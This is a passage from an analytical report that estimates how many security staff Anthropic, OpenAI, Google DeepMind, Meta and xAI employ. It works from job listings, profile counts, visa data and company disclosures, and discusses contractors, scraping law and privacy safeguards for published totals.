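| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical safety researchers at OpenAI | Author's estimate | 15 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical safety researchers at DeepMind | Author's estimate | 30 |

The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of about 13, and neither measures how many people protect the company's networks, offices or model weights. A company with many safety researchers doesn't necessarily have many security engineers.

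### Legal limits on collecting profiles

LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members from copying profiles with automated software and from creating false accounts. A researcher can search by hand within the site's limits, but using a program to open thousands of profiles breaks the agreement even if the profiles are public.

Courts have treated breaching LinkedIn's user agreement and breaking computer crime law as separate questions. The main case involved hiQ Labs, which used public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 a US appeals court found that copying pages open to everyone probably did not break the federal law against computer hacking. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached the user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop collecting the data.

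LinkedIn sued Proxycurl in January 2025, accusing it of using fake accounts to collect profiles, and Proxycurl closed that July. Berry and colleagues had used Proxycurl's data, so nobody can now repeat their study in the same way. Researchers who buy data from another vendor don't have to collect it themselves, but the supply could end just as suddenly, and they should ask how the vendor obtained the profiles. UK data protection law also treats the profiles of DeepMind's London staff as personal data, even when anyone can read them.

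### Why to publish totals only

A collected list of named security staff shows spies whom to approach, impersonate or threaten, even if each profile was harmless when the employee published it. Readers don't need the names to know the size of a team.

Totals can still identify people if the groups are small. "One hardware security engineer in Zurich" is nearly as revealing as a name. LinkedIn's minimum of 300 for advertising estimates protects its members from this. Researchers can set a lower minimum, such as ten, and merge any smaller group into a larger one. They should also delete the individual records after checking the count.

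Withholding the list of profiles makes the work harder to verify, because nobody else can inspect them. Researchers can partly make up for this by publishing their search terms, the search date, their rules for deciding who counts as security staff, and how many profiles they read and rejected. Another researcher could then repeat the search and compare totals without either publishing a list.

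## Contractors, suppliers and parent-company staff missing from both sources

Some people who protect an AI developer work for someone else, so the developer's job board doesn't advertise their jobs and their profiles usually name another employer. They include guards, agency staff, consultants and cloud providers' engineers. At Google DeepMind, Meta's AI groups and xAI, they also include the parent company's security staff. The working definition excludes anyone on an outside firm's payroll, so an employee count should omit them, but the omission matters when someone uses the count to compare how well protected two companies are.

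### Guards and control-room staff

Guards are the best-documented group. OpenAI's *Corporate Security Operations Manager, Mountain View* will lead "vendor-managed armed and unarmed security teams" across several shifts and locations. The manager will train the guards and assess their supervisors, but must arrange any corrective action through the firm that employs them. The *Corporate Security Operations Manager, London* will also manage a contract guard force, and OpenAI wants its *Security Operations Manager, Paris* to have experience managing security vendors or guards. Counting these listings gives three jobs. The listings suggest where OpenAI buys guard services, but they can't be used to work out how many guards it uses.

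Anthropic also uses security contractors. Its *Head of Resilience Operations, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* will choose the guard firms, set their service terms, decide whether to renew their contracts, and manage contracted staff at events. Its *Protective Services Program Manager* will oversee an outside firm's protection of executives.

The guards' own accounts support this. On 2 September 2026, security officers in San Francisco announced that they had authorised a strike. Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026) names Allied Universal, Securitas, GardaWorld, Prosegur and Inter-Con among the firms they were bargaining with. According to the local news site 48 Hills, officers said they protect companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Just over 100 people, including supporters, attended the rally, so the turnout can't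 be used to estimate how many guards each company has.

Hundreds of guards can work at a company without being its employees. Perkins Coie's *Unions Continue Their Organizing Success in Silicon Valley* (2017), a law firm's update, reports that a union had won the right to represent some 3,000 contract guards at technology companies. IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley security experts protecting Facebook and others form union* reports that about 600 Allied Universal guards worked at Facebook (now Meta). The Facebook figure is too old to use in a current estimate.

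A guard who works at Facebook for Allied Universal should name Allied Universal on a profile, so a search for Facebook staff would miss them. Some guards may name Facebook instead, and the search would then count people it should exclude. Who legally employs a contract worker can also be disputed. The US National Labor Relations Board case *Allied Universal and Google LLC/Alphabet, Inc., as Joint Employers* lists both companies as charged parties, though the title alone doesn't establish that Google was an employer of the workers involved.

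OpenAI's control room, which monitors cameras, alarms and doors, has both employees and contractors. Its *Corporate GSOC Manager* (2025) is responsible for full-time employees and contracted vendor staff. A month after advertising that job, the company advertised for a *Corporate Security GSOC Operator* (2025), a full-time job on its own payroll. The room operates day and night, so keeping one desk staffed takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Three desks would take about 13 people. Outsiders don't know how many desks there are or how many of the staff are employees, and a count could include an employee but miss a contractor doing the same work.

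### Why outsourcing distorts comparisons

xAI has hired at least some of its guards directly. xAI's *Security Officer*, an undated listing for Memphis, is for someone to patrol the company's properties and staff guard posts for $25 to $30 an hour, with health insurance and a pension plan. xAI may use outside guards as well. xAI's *Security Specialist*, also in Memphis, works alongside site guards and helps to oversee them, but the listing doesn't identify their employer.

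Under the working definition, xAI's own guards count as security staff, but OpenAI's contract guards don't. In an invented example, companies A and B each have 100 security engineers and 150 guards, but A employs its guards directly and B hires its guards through a contractor. The definition therefore gives A 250 security staff and B 100. Professional networking sites cover manual workers less well, so the example assumes that 80% of engineers and 20% of guards have a findable profile. It also assumes that no contract guard names B as their employer. A profile search would then find 110 security staff at A and 80 at B.

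| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| People protecting the company | 250 | 250 |
| Security employees | 250 | 100 |
| Profiles found | 110 | 80 |
| Estimate, assuming 80% coverage for everyone | 138 | 100 |

Perfect payroll data would show A with two and a half times as many security staff as B, although the same number of people protect each company. The profile estimate shows a smaller gap only because it misses most of A's guards, which makes it 112 too low for A's employees, while its figure for B's is correct. Someone who saw only the estimates might conclude that A had hired 38 more engineers than B.

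Guards also make headcount a less reliable measure of spending. At $30 an hour, a full-time guard earns about $62,000 a year. Anthropic's risk engineering job, described earlier, pays $320,000 to $405,000, so even the lowest salary in that range would cover five guards. A company that replaced one engineer with five guards would have four more security employees for about the same money, but would probably be no better at stopping someone from copying model weights over a network.

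A company's security headcount can rise when it makes its contract guards employees, even if no new guards start work. Gizmodo reported that Apple had made its security officers employees while Facebook and others continued to use contractors. Anyone tracking Apple's security headcount would have seen it rise as a result. Anthropic's could rise in the same way, though by less, because its analyst for contractor security and access will also work on "contractor-to-employee conversions".

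It is therefore better to report guards and control-room staff separately from engineers. The engineering totals are easier to compare, but they still leave out engineers who work through an agency.

### What is known about the size of the contract workforce

The Anthropic analyst's job includes regularly reviewing contractors' access, which is good evidence that the company uses contractors. The analyst will also manage relationships with "staffing agencies for the security organization", and this suggests that some contractors work in security itself.

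These duties don't show how many security contractors Anthropic has. It would need access reviews whether it had 50 contractors or 5,000, and the job covers contractors throughout the company. Only the duty involving agencies suggests security contractors, and Anthropic might use those agencies mainly to find candidates for permanent jobs.

Google and Meta have larger and better-known contract workforces, but the available figures cover much more than security. In March 2019 Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 employees, according to an internal document cited in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted. Temporary and contract workers were therefore about 54% of Google's combined workforce.

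On an undated page about its "extended workforce", Google lists physical security among the services it buys from specialist firms. Employees of such firms make up the "overwhelming majority" of this workforce, while temporary staff make up about 3% and independent contractors less than 0.5%. Most of these workers therefore work for another company, and accurate profiles would list that company as their employer.

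The 54% figure is unreliable for security teams because Google also outsources cafés, transport and customer support, and the mix of employees and contractors could be very different among the engineers who protect its networks. The figure is also more than seven years old.

Meta's best-known number is harder to use, though it sounds more relevant. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) claimed 40,000 people "working on safety and security". Wagner's *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (2021) first called them employees, then quoted a spokesman explaining that they included outside contractors who moderate content. Content moderators decide which posts to remove, so most of them would fall outside the working definition even if Meta employed them directly.

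Meta was still using the figure in 2026. The Global Filipino Magazine's *Meta tells Philippine gov’t it has 40,000 people and $30B fighting misinformation* reports that the company gave a figure of around 40,000 in reply to a government letter of 10 April. Meta's workforce was almost 79,000 at the end of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). If all 40,000 were employees, about half the company would work on safety and security.

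The total of 40,000 has also barely changed since 2021, although Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022. Contractors may have replaced some of the employees who left, or Meta may have kept using an old round number. Either way, the figure doesn't give even a rough upper limit on the number of people who protect Meta's models.

Meta's reliance on contractors also varies by country and type of work. The Irish Times' *Thousands of Meta contractors in State could be hit by knock-on effect* (2022) describes thousands of contractors in Ireland alongside 3,000 direct employees. Meta hired the contractors through firms such as Accenture for work including content moderation and recruitment, which let it add or cut staff quickly. A contract workforce that changes this fast would make an old ratio unreliable even if it had once been accurate for security.

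### Outside specialists and cloud providers

Companies also hire consultancies for technical security work. Penetration testers attack a client's systems with its permission and report the weaknesses they find. Other consultants design defences or help after a break-in. These consultants' profiles normally name the consultancy, and confidentiality terms may stop them from naming the client.

Evaluation firms test AI models for dangerous abilities or try to get past their safeguards. Much of this work protects the public, so the working definition would exclude it even if the developer's own employees did it. Testing whether an AI agent can escape from the developer's systems is closer to security work.

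Glass.ai included bug-bounty researchers in its estimate of safety staff, but they may have full-time jobs elsewhere. If their profiles mention a developer whose systems they have tested, they can raise a profile-based count of that developer's staff.

When a developer rents computers from a cloud provider, the provider's staff look after the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the developer controls its own accounts, settings and data. The xAI engineer for Azure Government, for example, would secure the company's systems on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's own engineers also serve many other customers, so there is no sensible way to assign a number of them to xAI.

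The boundary between a company's own security staff and outside staff is also unclear in data centres. OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* will set technical requirements for security across a "diverse portfolio of data center environments". The guards and technicians who apply those requirements may work for the building's owner or another supplier.

These groups are likely to leave different traces:

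| Group | Likely trace in the developer's listings | Likely employer on a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Contract guards | Jobs managing guard firms | Guard firm |
| Agency staff in security | Jobs managing agencies or contractor access | Agency, or sometimes the developer |
| Penetration testers and consultants | Jobs managing outside testing | Consultancy |
| Evaluators | Jobs working with outside testers | Evaluation firm |
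| Bug-bounty researchers | Jobs running the reward programme | Main employer, or self-employed |
| Cloud providers' staff | Jobs securing rented systems | Cloud provider |
| Parent company's security staff | Usually none, because the parent advertises the jobs | Parent company |

Some job listings show that a company uses outside security workers or plans to. Counting these listings would not reveal how many such workers there are, because a single manager may be responsible for any number of them.

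### Security staff at Google, Meta and SpaceX

A count of DeepMind's own staff will probably miss the Google employees who help to protect it, which makes DeepMind hard to compare with OpenAI. OpenAI advertises its own jobs for office security, the control room and data centres, while DeepMind may rely on Google for all of this. A guard at a DeepMind office could also work for an outside firm contracted by Google, and would then be missing from both DeepMind's job postings and a count of Google's employees.

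Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. If Google assigned 50 of its engineers to protect DeepMind's model weights, DeepMind's job board would show no increase. If DeepMind stopped advertising security jobs, it might have cut back, or Google might have taken over the work. The same problem could arise with Meta's AI groups.

xAI's change of name could affect counts of its guards too. xAI's *Porter* (2026), a Memphis job that an investor's site lists under xAI, begins with a description of SpaceX and calls the AI business "SpaceXSI". If the company now advertises guard jobs in the same way, security hiring in Memphis could appear to fall.

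### When a count of employees is enough

A count of employees still measures in-house capacity, which for some purposes matters more than the total number of people involved. A consultant can report that too many researchers have access to the model weights, but redesigning that access without stopping the research usually takes someone who knows the company's systems. Employees are also more likely to stay long enough to maintain what they build.

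A count from these sources can help show whether a company is building up its own security engineering, or how hard it is competing for scarce specialists. It can also show growth within one company, provided the company hasn't moved work between employees and contractors in the meantime. The count is most useful for these purposes when it excludes security guards. Even then, it will understate the capacity of a team that relies on agency engineers.

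The count alone does not show how many people protect a company in total, which company spends the most on security, or whose offices are best guarded. Including every contractor would still not allow a comparison of office security, because each contractor with a door badge or a system account is another person an intruder could bribe or impersonate. This is one reason a company needs someone to review contractors' access.

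### Security work done by AI

AI tools can do security work without adding to headcount. Anthropic's risk engineering team is rebuilding its work around automation. It wants to hire an engineer to build tools that use Claude to classify incoming risks, help prioritize them, and watch for new ones as other teams release software. Anthropic prefers candidates who have already built AI agents or similar tools for security work.

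OpenAI uses AI in physical security too. The manager of its control room will oversee "ambient AI analytics" alongside cameras and door controls. In a senior corporate security listing that The Rundown AI reposted, the company asks for experience with "AI-enabled security platforms" and with using technology for "automation and scale".

These listings indicate what the companies want to build or operate, but not how many people the tools replace. Anthropic is hiring an engineer to create its tools, so the immediate effect is one more security job. AI agents also create work. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for an engineer to isolate the agents on its systems and control what they can access.

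If the tools work well, 100 security staff in 2026 may be able to review more software or investigate more alerts than 100 could in 2024. A team could then get more done without growing, and a company could do as much work as a rival that has more staff. Comparisons across years are most likely to mislead for jobs such as sorting alerts, where software can take over some routine work. Guard posts should be less affected because someone still has to be there in person.

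## Company figures that can test the counts

Anthropic seems to be the only one of the five employers with dated public figures on its security staffing. There are three: a former employee's account, a percentage from 2024 and an announcement from August 2026. None gives the security team's exact size, but readers can combine them with the company's total headcount to check whether an outside count is plausible.

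| Date of figure | Figure | Who is counted | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Two people, both part-time | Anthropic's security team | A few helpers outside the team |
| February 2024 | "A few dozen" people, due to double soon | Anthropic's security team | Comes from someone who had left |
| May 2024 | Around 8% of employees | Staff in "security-adjacent areas" | No definition |
| August 2026 | About 150 engineers moved | Staff sent to security, reliability and privacy | Covers three functions |

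### A former employee's account

The two earliest figures come from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk Jeffrey Ladish gave in February 2024. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI systems. He recalled that in 2022 the team consisted of him and one colleague, both part-time, with some help from a few other people. By the time of the talk, he said, the team had "a few dozen people" and was due to double soon.

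Ladish saw the 2022 team himself. About five months after the talk, he added a note explaining that his comments on Anthropic reflected his outside understanding, so his 2024 figure is second-hand, though probably well informed. "A few dozen" could mean about 24 to 60 people, and the planned doubling had no date. He may also have rounded up, since he mentioned the growth as a reason for optimism in an otherwise gloomy talk.

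### What 8% could include

In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 20 May 2024, Anthropic wrote that around 8% of all its employees were working on "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected the share to grow as models became more valuable to attackers. The policy sets out which safeguards a model needs before Anthropic trains or releases it.

The phrase "security-adjacent" probably covers more than the security team. Anthropic was preparing ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing model weights. It considered the takeover of an employee's computer the most serious risk, so it was building a system that requires more than one person to approve access and limits how long that access lasts. Engineers who maintain the company's research software could have done much of that work without belonging to the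 security team. The same post credits the Security, Alignment Science, and Trust and Safety teams with developing ASL-3, so Anthropic may have counted some people from the last two as security-adjacent.

Anthropic also had a reason to choose a broad phrase, because it published the post shortly before an international AI summit to show that it took its policy seriously. The percentage covers only employees, so it presumably excludes contract guards and consultants.

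### Do the 2024 figures agree?

Turning 8% into a number of people requires Anthropic's headcount in May 2024, which the post doesn't give, but figures from before and after that date provide limits. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 in less than a year. That year was almost certainly 2023, because Contrary Research quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in under a year. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), the company's registration statement gives about 940 employees at the end of 2024. The difference between 950 and 940 could be rounding.

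The security-adjacent group had between 24 people (8% of 300) and about 75 (8% of 940). The range narrows if Anthropic grew steadily from 300 employees on 1 January 2024 to 940 at the end of December. It would then have had about 470 employees on 20 May if it grew by the same percentage each month, or about 550 if it added the same number each month, and 8% of those totals is 37 to 44 people. Amodei said that Anthropic deliberately slowed its hiring after the rapid growth, so more of the new employees may have joined early in the year, and the group may have been somewhat larger than this estimate.

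The result fits Ladish's "few dozen", but this is weak evidence because both figures are so vague that they would agree for almost any team of 24 to 60 people. Ladish may also have heard his number from people at Anthropic, in which case the company is the source of both. The comparison does make it unlikely that Anthropic had as few as five or as many as 200 security staff in early 2024.

It also suggests that the team had not yet doubled as planned by 20 May. If it had grown from 30 people in February to 60 by that date, it would have made up 11% to 13% of the company's employees, well above 8%. "Security-adjacent" probably includes people outside the team, so the gap would be even larger for the team itself. The team may have started with closer to 20 people, or the new hires may have arrived later in the year.

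### Checking a profile count from 2024

A researcher could use profile data that covers past years to count Anthropic's security staff as of May 2024, then compare the result with the company's figure. This is one of the few ways to estimate coverage.

Suppose a search of the historical data finds 25 people who really worked in security at Anthropic on that date. If the team had 37 to 44 members, coverage was between 57% and 68%. But if a third of the security-adjacent staff belonged to neighbouring teams, the security team had only 25 to 29 members, and coverage was between 86% and 100%. The search could therefore have missed two-fifths of the team or nobody, depending on how many of the security-adjacent staff belonged to it.

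A researcher could reduce this uncertainty by making two counts, one of people with clear security jobs and another that adds people doing related work, such as access controls for research software. The wider count is fairer to compare with the 8%. Even then, coverage in 2024 may not apply to 2026, because a company that has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024 has many more new hires, whose profiles may be out of date.

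### Total headcounts since 2024

IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives about the same total from the amended filing of 2 November. Both totals cover all employees, not just those in security. The filing's limits on share sales apply to some consultants as well as employees, so Anthropic apparently pays some consultants partly in shares. The limits don't show how many consultants it has or whether any of them work in security.

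According to the reports, Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year after September 2025, so it had roughly 5,300 ÷ 2.7 = 1,960 employees at the start of that year. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 at $35 billion. Financial Express reports that this was about 1,200% more than a year earlier, or 13 times as much, and that revenue per employee was $1.4 million then. Dividing $35 billion by 13 and then by $1.4 million gives a second estimate of about 1,920 employees. The two estimates differ by 2%, although both rely on figures from the same company.

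| Date | Anthropic employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | Pasricha |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | Filing, reported by IBTimes UK |
| 30 September 2025 | About 1,920 to 1,960 | Calculated from growth and revenue |
| 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | Filing, reported by IBTimes UK and Financial Express |

Some unofficial totals don't fit this series. Contrary Research gives 1,097 employees "as of 2025", which is plausible for early that year. But it also reports a 471% increase since 2022, which implies about 192 employees in 2022, more than twice the 85 that Pasricha reported for the start of 2023. Researchers adjusting a profile count to match the company's total should therefore use the filing where possible.

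The official totals also show how much slow profile updates could matter. Anthropic gained about 3,340 employees in the year to September 2026, or about 280 a month. If new employees took three months to update their profiles, about 840 employees, or 16% of the company, would have been missing from a profile search at the end of September. The search would miss a similar share of the security team if that team grew at the same rate as the company, and a larger share if it grew faster.

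Company growth can test listing counts too. To keep 8% of its employees in security-adjacent work while adding 3,340 people, Anthropic would have needed about 270 more security-adjacent employees over the year. One job site found 29 Anthropic security listings in July 2026. If Anthropic always had about 29 listings open, and each closed after 75 days (the middle of the usual range on Greenhouse) with one hire, it would have hired about 140 people in a year. This is about half the number needed, before counting replacements for anyone who left.

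Anthropic may have made several hires through some listings, or filled jobs without advertising them. The job site's category may also be much narrower than "security-adjacent". Or the 8% share may have fallen, despite Anthropic's expectation that it would grow. The comparison doesn't show which of these explanations apply, but it gives some reason to doubt that the 29 listings represented all of Anthropic's security hiring.

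There is reason to think the share has changed since 2024, but the direction is unclear. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the amended filing that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A security team that grew only as fast as the company would have far more code per person to protect. Anthropic could respond by hiring more security staff or by having Claude check more of the code. Without a newer percentage, the estimate of about 420 people (8% of 5,300) assumes that these changes cancelled out.

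After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei said that the company's talent would have to be directed "even more so than it has already" towards checking that AI systems are safe and secure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He gave no number to test the counts against, and he may have been referring more to safety research than to guarding networks and model weights.

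### Totals at the other four employers

Official totals are less useful for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI groups and xAI because they cover the whole parent company. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 gives 183,323 employees. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the security team's estimated share of that total would change the result by 183 people, which could be more than DeepMind's whole security team. Meta's total of almost 79,000 at the end of 2025 has the same problem. Meta also says 40,000 people work on safety and security, but that number includes outside content moderators.

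Even a separate total for SpaceX's AI business would include engineers, researchers and the staff of the social network X. For OpenAI, the closest available figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported that the company planned to almost double its headcount in 2026. That plan covers the whole company and may not be carried out.

Stock-market rules are unlikely to fill these gaps. Companies listed in the United States must state how many people they employ if the number is important for understanding the business. Their annual reports must also explain how they manage cybersecurity risks and which managers are responsible. Neither rule requires companies to report the number of security staff. Anthropic's first annual report, for 2026, should describe how the company organises its security but may not give the size of the team.

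### The transfer of 150 engineers

The most recent of the three figures comes from Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which described moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is 2.8% of the company's headcount a month later, and about twice the largest possible size of the security-adjacent group in May 2024.

Only some of these engineers count as security staff under the working definition. Reliability engineers keep a service running when equipment fails or demand rises, and most of that work does not involve defending against intruders. Privacy engineers control how the company stores and uses personal information, and some of them count as security staff because they protect data. The total alone gives no reason to assume an even split, which would put 50 engineers in each area.

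Transfers also complicate the bookkeeping in the first section, which included only people who joined or left the team. A company that moves its own staff needs two more terms:

stock at the end = stock at the start + hires + transfers in − departures − transfers out

Job boards show none of these transfers. Anthropic could have added several dozen people to its security team in a few weeks without publishing a listing. The number of listings could even fall if transferred engineers filled advertised jobs. An outsider who saw fewer security openings in September than in July might conclude that Anthropic had lost interest in security, even though its team was growing quickly.

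Profiles may not show the change either. A software engineer who moves from a product team to security may keep the same title and employer, and has little reason to edit a profile. Suppose a search finds 180 members of a 300-person security team, or 60% coverage. The company then transfers 75 engineers to the team, and none of them updates a profile. Coverage falls to 180 out of 375, or 48%. A researcher who still assumes 60% will again estimate 300 people and miss the entire increase.

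Transferred engineers may also return to their old teams after a few months, which would shrink the security team without anyone leaving the company. Reporting the 150 separately is therefore better until there is evidence of how many work in security and how long they will stay. They may also contribute differently from experienced security staff. A product engineer can fix known weaknesses in code they already understand, but may never have investigated a break-in.

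### Visa filings as a further check

US visa records also provide official information about jobs, but they cover only some employees. To hire someone on an H-1B visa, the main US work visa for jobs that require a degree, a company must first file a labor condition application with the Department of Labor. The department publishes data from these applications, including the employer, job title, occupation code, workplace and pay. It publishes similar data for many jobs in which employers sponsor foreign workers for permanent residence.

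The employer provides this information to the government, so it doesn't depend on whether employees keep a profile. The records could also help identify security jobs with generic titles. If a company files an application for a "Member of Technical Staff" under the occupation code for information security analysts, the job is probably in security. But employers may also file security engineers under the code for software developers, so someone counting security jobs should search both titles and codes, and treat the result as a minimum.

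Most of the gaps arise because H-1B records leave out US citizens, permanent residents, and foreign workers on other visas, such as the O-1 for people with extraordinary ability. The records will show almost none of the staff whose jobs require a Top Secret clearance, because only citizens can hold one. Guards will also be missing, since their jobs don't normally require a degree. DeepMind's London staff don't need US visas, and Google may file for DeepMind's US staff under its own name.

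The number of applications can also differ from the number of employees, because one application can cover several jobs and one worker can need several applications over the years, for extensions or a change of workplace. Some applications never lead to a hire. The published data shows how many positions are for new employment, a change of employer or the continuation of an existing job, so an outsider looking for new hires can exclude extensions. But the data doesn't name the workers, which prevents outsiders from linking several applications to the same person.

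Suppose a company has 200 security staff, of whom 20% hold H-1B visas. If each of these 40 people needs a new application every three years, the company will file about 13 a year. An outsider who saw 13 applications and knew the 20% share would estimate 13 × 3 ÷ 0.20 = 195 staff. With a 10% share, the estimate would be 390. Outsiders don't know the share for security teams, and it probably differs between companies.

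Visa records are therefore more useful for checking details than for estimating a total. They can confirm that a company employs, or plans to employ, people in a certain kind of security job, and show which city they work in. They can also show whether jobs with generic titles at a company involve security work. Even without names, a rare title, workplace and salary together could identify one person, so a published count should merge small groups here too.

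## Turning listings and profiles into an estimated team size

A team's current size is its earlier size plus hires and transfers in, minus departures and transfers out. A profile search estimates the current size directly, once the researcher corrects the count for precision and coverage. Listings help estimate only hires, and only if the researcher knows how many people the company hires per listing.

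Transfers matter more in security than in many other fields. In a survey by ISACA (2025), an association for IT security and auditing professionals, 46% of respondents said that more than half of their cybersecurity staff had come from roles outside the field. Some of those people must have changed employer at the same time, perhaps by answering a job advertisement, but others would have moved within a company without one. Only 29% of organisations were training other staff to move into security, down from 41% a year earlier, so internal moves may be getting less common. Anthropic is an exception, as it moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy in August 2026.

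### How many hires a listing produces

*The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) used a large government survey of employers to study how quickly individual US workplaces fill vacant jobs. Fast-growing employers filled jobs much more quickly than slow-growing ones. The rate at which jobs were filled was lower at large employers and higher where staff turnover was high. It differed by a factor of four between major industry groups and fell when national employment rose.

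A researcher who uses a hiring rate from another industry could be wrong by a factor of four. Even a rate from the right industry may not fit a company like Anthropic, whose headcount grew by about 170% in a year. Anthropic probably fills jobs faster than a typical technology company, although its hiring may slow as it grows.

*The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009), the working-paper version of the study, estimates that more than one in six hires never involve a vacancy as the survey defines it. This is probably a better guide to unadvertised hiring than the earlier figure of more than 40%, which includes some advertised jobs.

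Newer surveys suggest that security jobs are slow to fill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions* (2025), 39% of ISACA's respondents said that hiring above entry level takes three to six months, and 38% said the same of entry-level jobs. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports that 55% of senior hires take six months or longer. If each listing leads to one hire after three to six months, ten listings imply about two or three hires a month.

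Those surveys cover all kinds of organisations, so measuring the rate at the company itself is better. Two job sites allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. Jobera (2026) showed 393 open positions on 22 May 2026 and 147 that had closed that month. Dividing the open positions by the closed ones suggests that a listing stays open for about 2.7 months, or 80 days, which is within the usual range for Greenhouse boards. Zero G Talent labelled 375 Anthropic jobs "filled" on 12 May and 392 three days later, a pace of about 170 a month. The "filled" count overstates hires, because a company can also close a listing by cancelling or reposting it.

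Anthropic grew by about 280 employees a month, net of departures, in the year to September 2026. That is 1.6 to 1.9 people for every listing that closed, if May was a typical month and the two sites recorded most of the closures. Some listings must have led to several hires, or Anthropic filled many jobs without a listing. Its listing for a Staff+ Software Security Engineer could easily have led to several hires. It covers four areas of work, from protecting login credentials to securing cloud systems, and says each engineer will own one or two of them. It was still open more than six months after Anthropic first published it.

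Jobera's numbers may be unreliable, though, because it gives 18 days as the average for an Anthropic listing, while nearly all the listings on the same page are about two months old.

### Anthropic from its share of staff

The quickest estimate applies the 8% that Anthropic reported for "security-adjacent areas" in May 2024 to its 5,300 employees in September 2026. This gives 424 people, assuming the share stayed the same while the company grew about tenfold.

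Security's share could have risen or fallen. Denain and Hutcheson found that jobs helping customers adopt AI rose from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's openings in the year to March 2026. If sales and customer teams grew faster than the rest of the company, security's share would have fallen. But the August transfer alone could have added up to 2.8 percentage points.

A share of 4% would give 212 people and a share of 12% would give 636. These percentages are assumptions, chosen to show how the estimate changes if the true share is 50% lower or higher.

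### Anthropic from its listings

The listings offer another way to estimate how many security staff Anthropic has added since the end of 2024. Based on headcounts from IBTimes UK, the company grew from 940 to 5,300 people in 21 months, a net gain of 4,360, or about 208 a month. Rocketlist's *The AI Hiring Index* (2026) counted 383 open Anthropic roles in July 2026. Dividing 208 by 383 gives about 0.54 net joiners per listing per month.

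The figure of 383 open Anthropic jobs is reasonable for mid-2026. Zero G Talent listed 404 on 12 May, and refresh.cv listed 379 in early June. Ladders listed only 186 later that month, so it probably covers about half of the board. Anthropic may have advertised fewer jobs earlier in the year, since jobswithgpt tracked 310 in January, and its data can include duplicates, according to the site.

The number of security listings is harder to settle. The narrowest usable count is the 12 or so protective jobs on *Anthropic Jobs* in May. Two of the 12 are the same job in San Francisco and London, so there may be only 11 distinct jobs. The broadest is the 29 on hotfix.jobs in July. Each count goes with the total from the nearest date:

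| | Narrow count, May 2026 | Broad count, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security listings | 12 | 29 |
| All Anthropic listings | 404 | 383 |
| Security's share of listings | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Net joiners per listing per month | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Net security joiners per month | 6 | 16 |
| Net security joiners over 21 months | 130 | 330 |
| Security staff at the end of 2024, at 8% of 940 | 75 | 75 |
| Estimated security staff, 30 September 2026 | 205 | 405 |

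The rate based on Anthropic's own growth already accounts for listings that produce several hires and for jobs that Anthropic never advertised, so the estimate doesn't need another sixth added. It also accounts for departures, because it is based on net joiners. Both points hold only if security is like the rest of the company in these respects.

The estimate's biggest weakness is that it uses one day's listings to represent 21 months of hiring. Anthropic gained about 110 people a month for the first nine months and about 280 a month after that. If security's share of listings was constant, the faster hiring doesn't affect the total. But if the share was 3.0% until September 2025 and 7.6% afterwards, the estimate would be about 360 people. Saved snapshots of the listings from 2025 would show whether the share changed.

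Security listings may also lead to fewer hires than Anthropic's average listing, which leads to 0.54 hires a month. If each security listing led to one hire every three to six months, or 0.17 to 0.33 a month, 29 listings would lead to 5 to 10 hires a month instead of 16.

### Which inputs matter most

Some inputs hardly affect the results, while others can halve them. The table changes one input at a time, starting from 424 for the share calculation and 405 for the broad listing calculation:

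| Calculation | Changed input | New result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 4% of staff instead of 8% | 212 | −212 |
| Share | 12% of staff instead of 8% | 636 | +212 |
| Share | Headcount of 5,250 instead of 5,300 | 420 | −4 |
| Listings | 12 security listings out of 404 instead of 29 out of 383 | 205 | −200 |
| Listings | Security listings bring in half as many people as the average listing | 240 | −165 |
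| Listings | All 150 transferred engineers joined security | 555 | +150 |
| Listings | 310 listings in total instead of 383 | 483 | +78 |
| Listings | 50 security staff at the end of 2024 instead of 75 | 380 | −25 |

The share calculation depends almost entirely on the percentage, so better headcount data would barely improve it. In the listing calculation, the definition of a security job has the largest effect. That effect could be even larger, because Fast AI Jobs counted only five "Security Engineer" openings in June. Using that count with the 379 listings from the same week would give a team of about 133, which is almost certainly too low.

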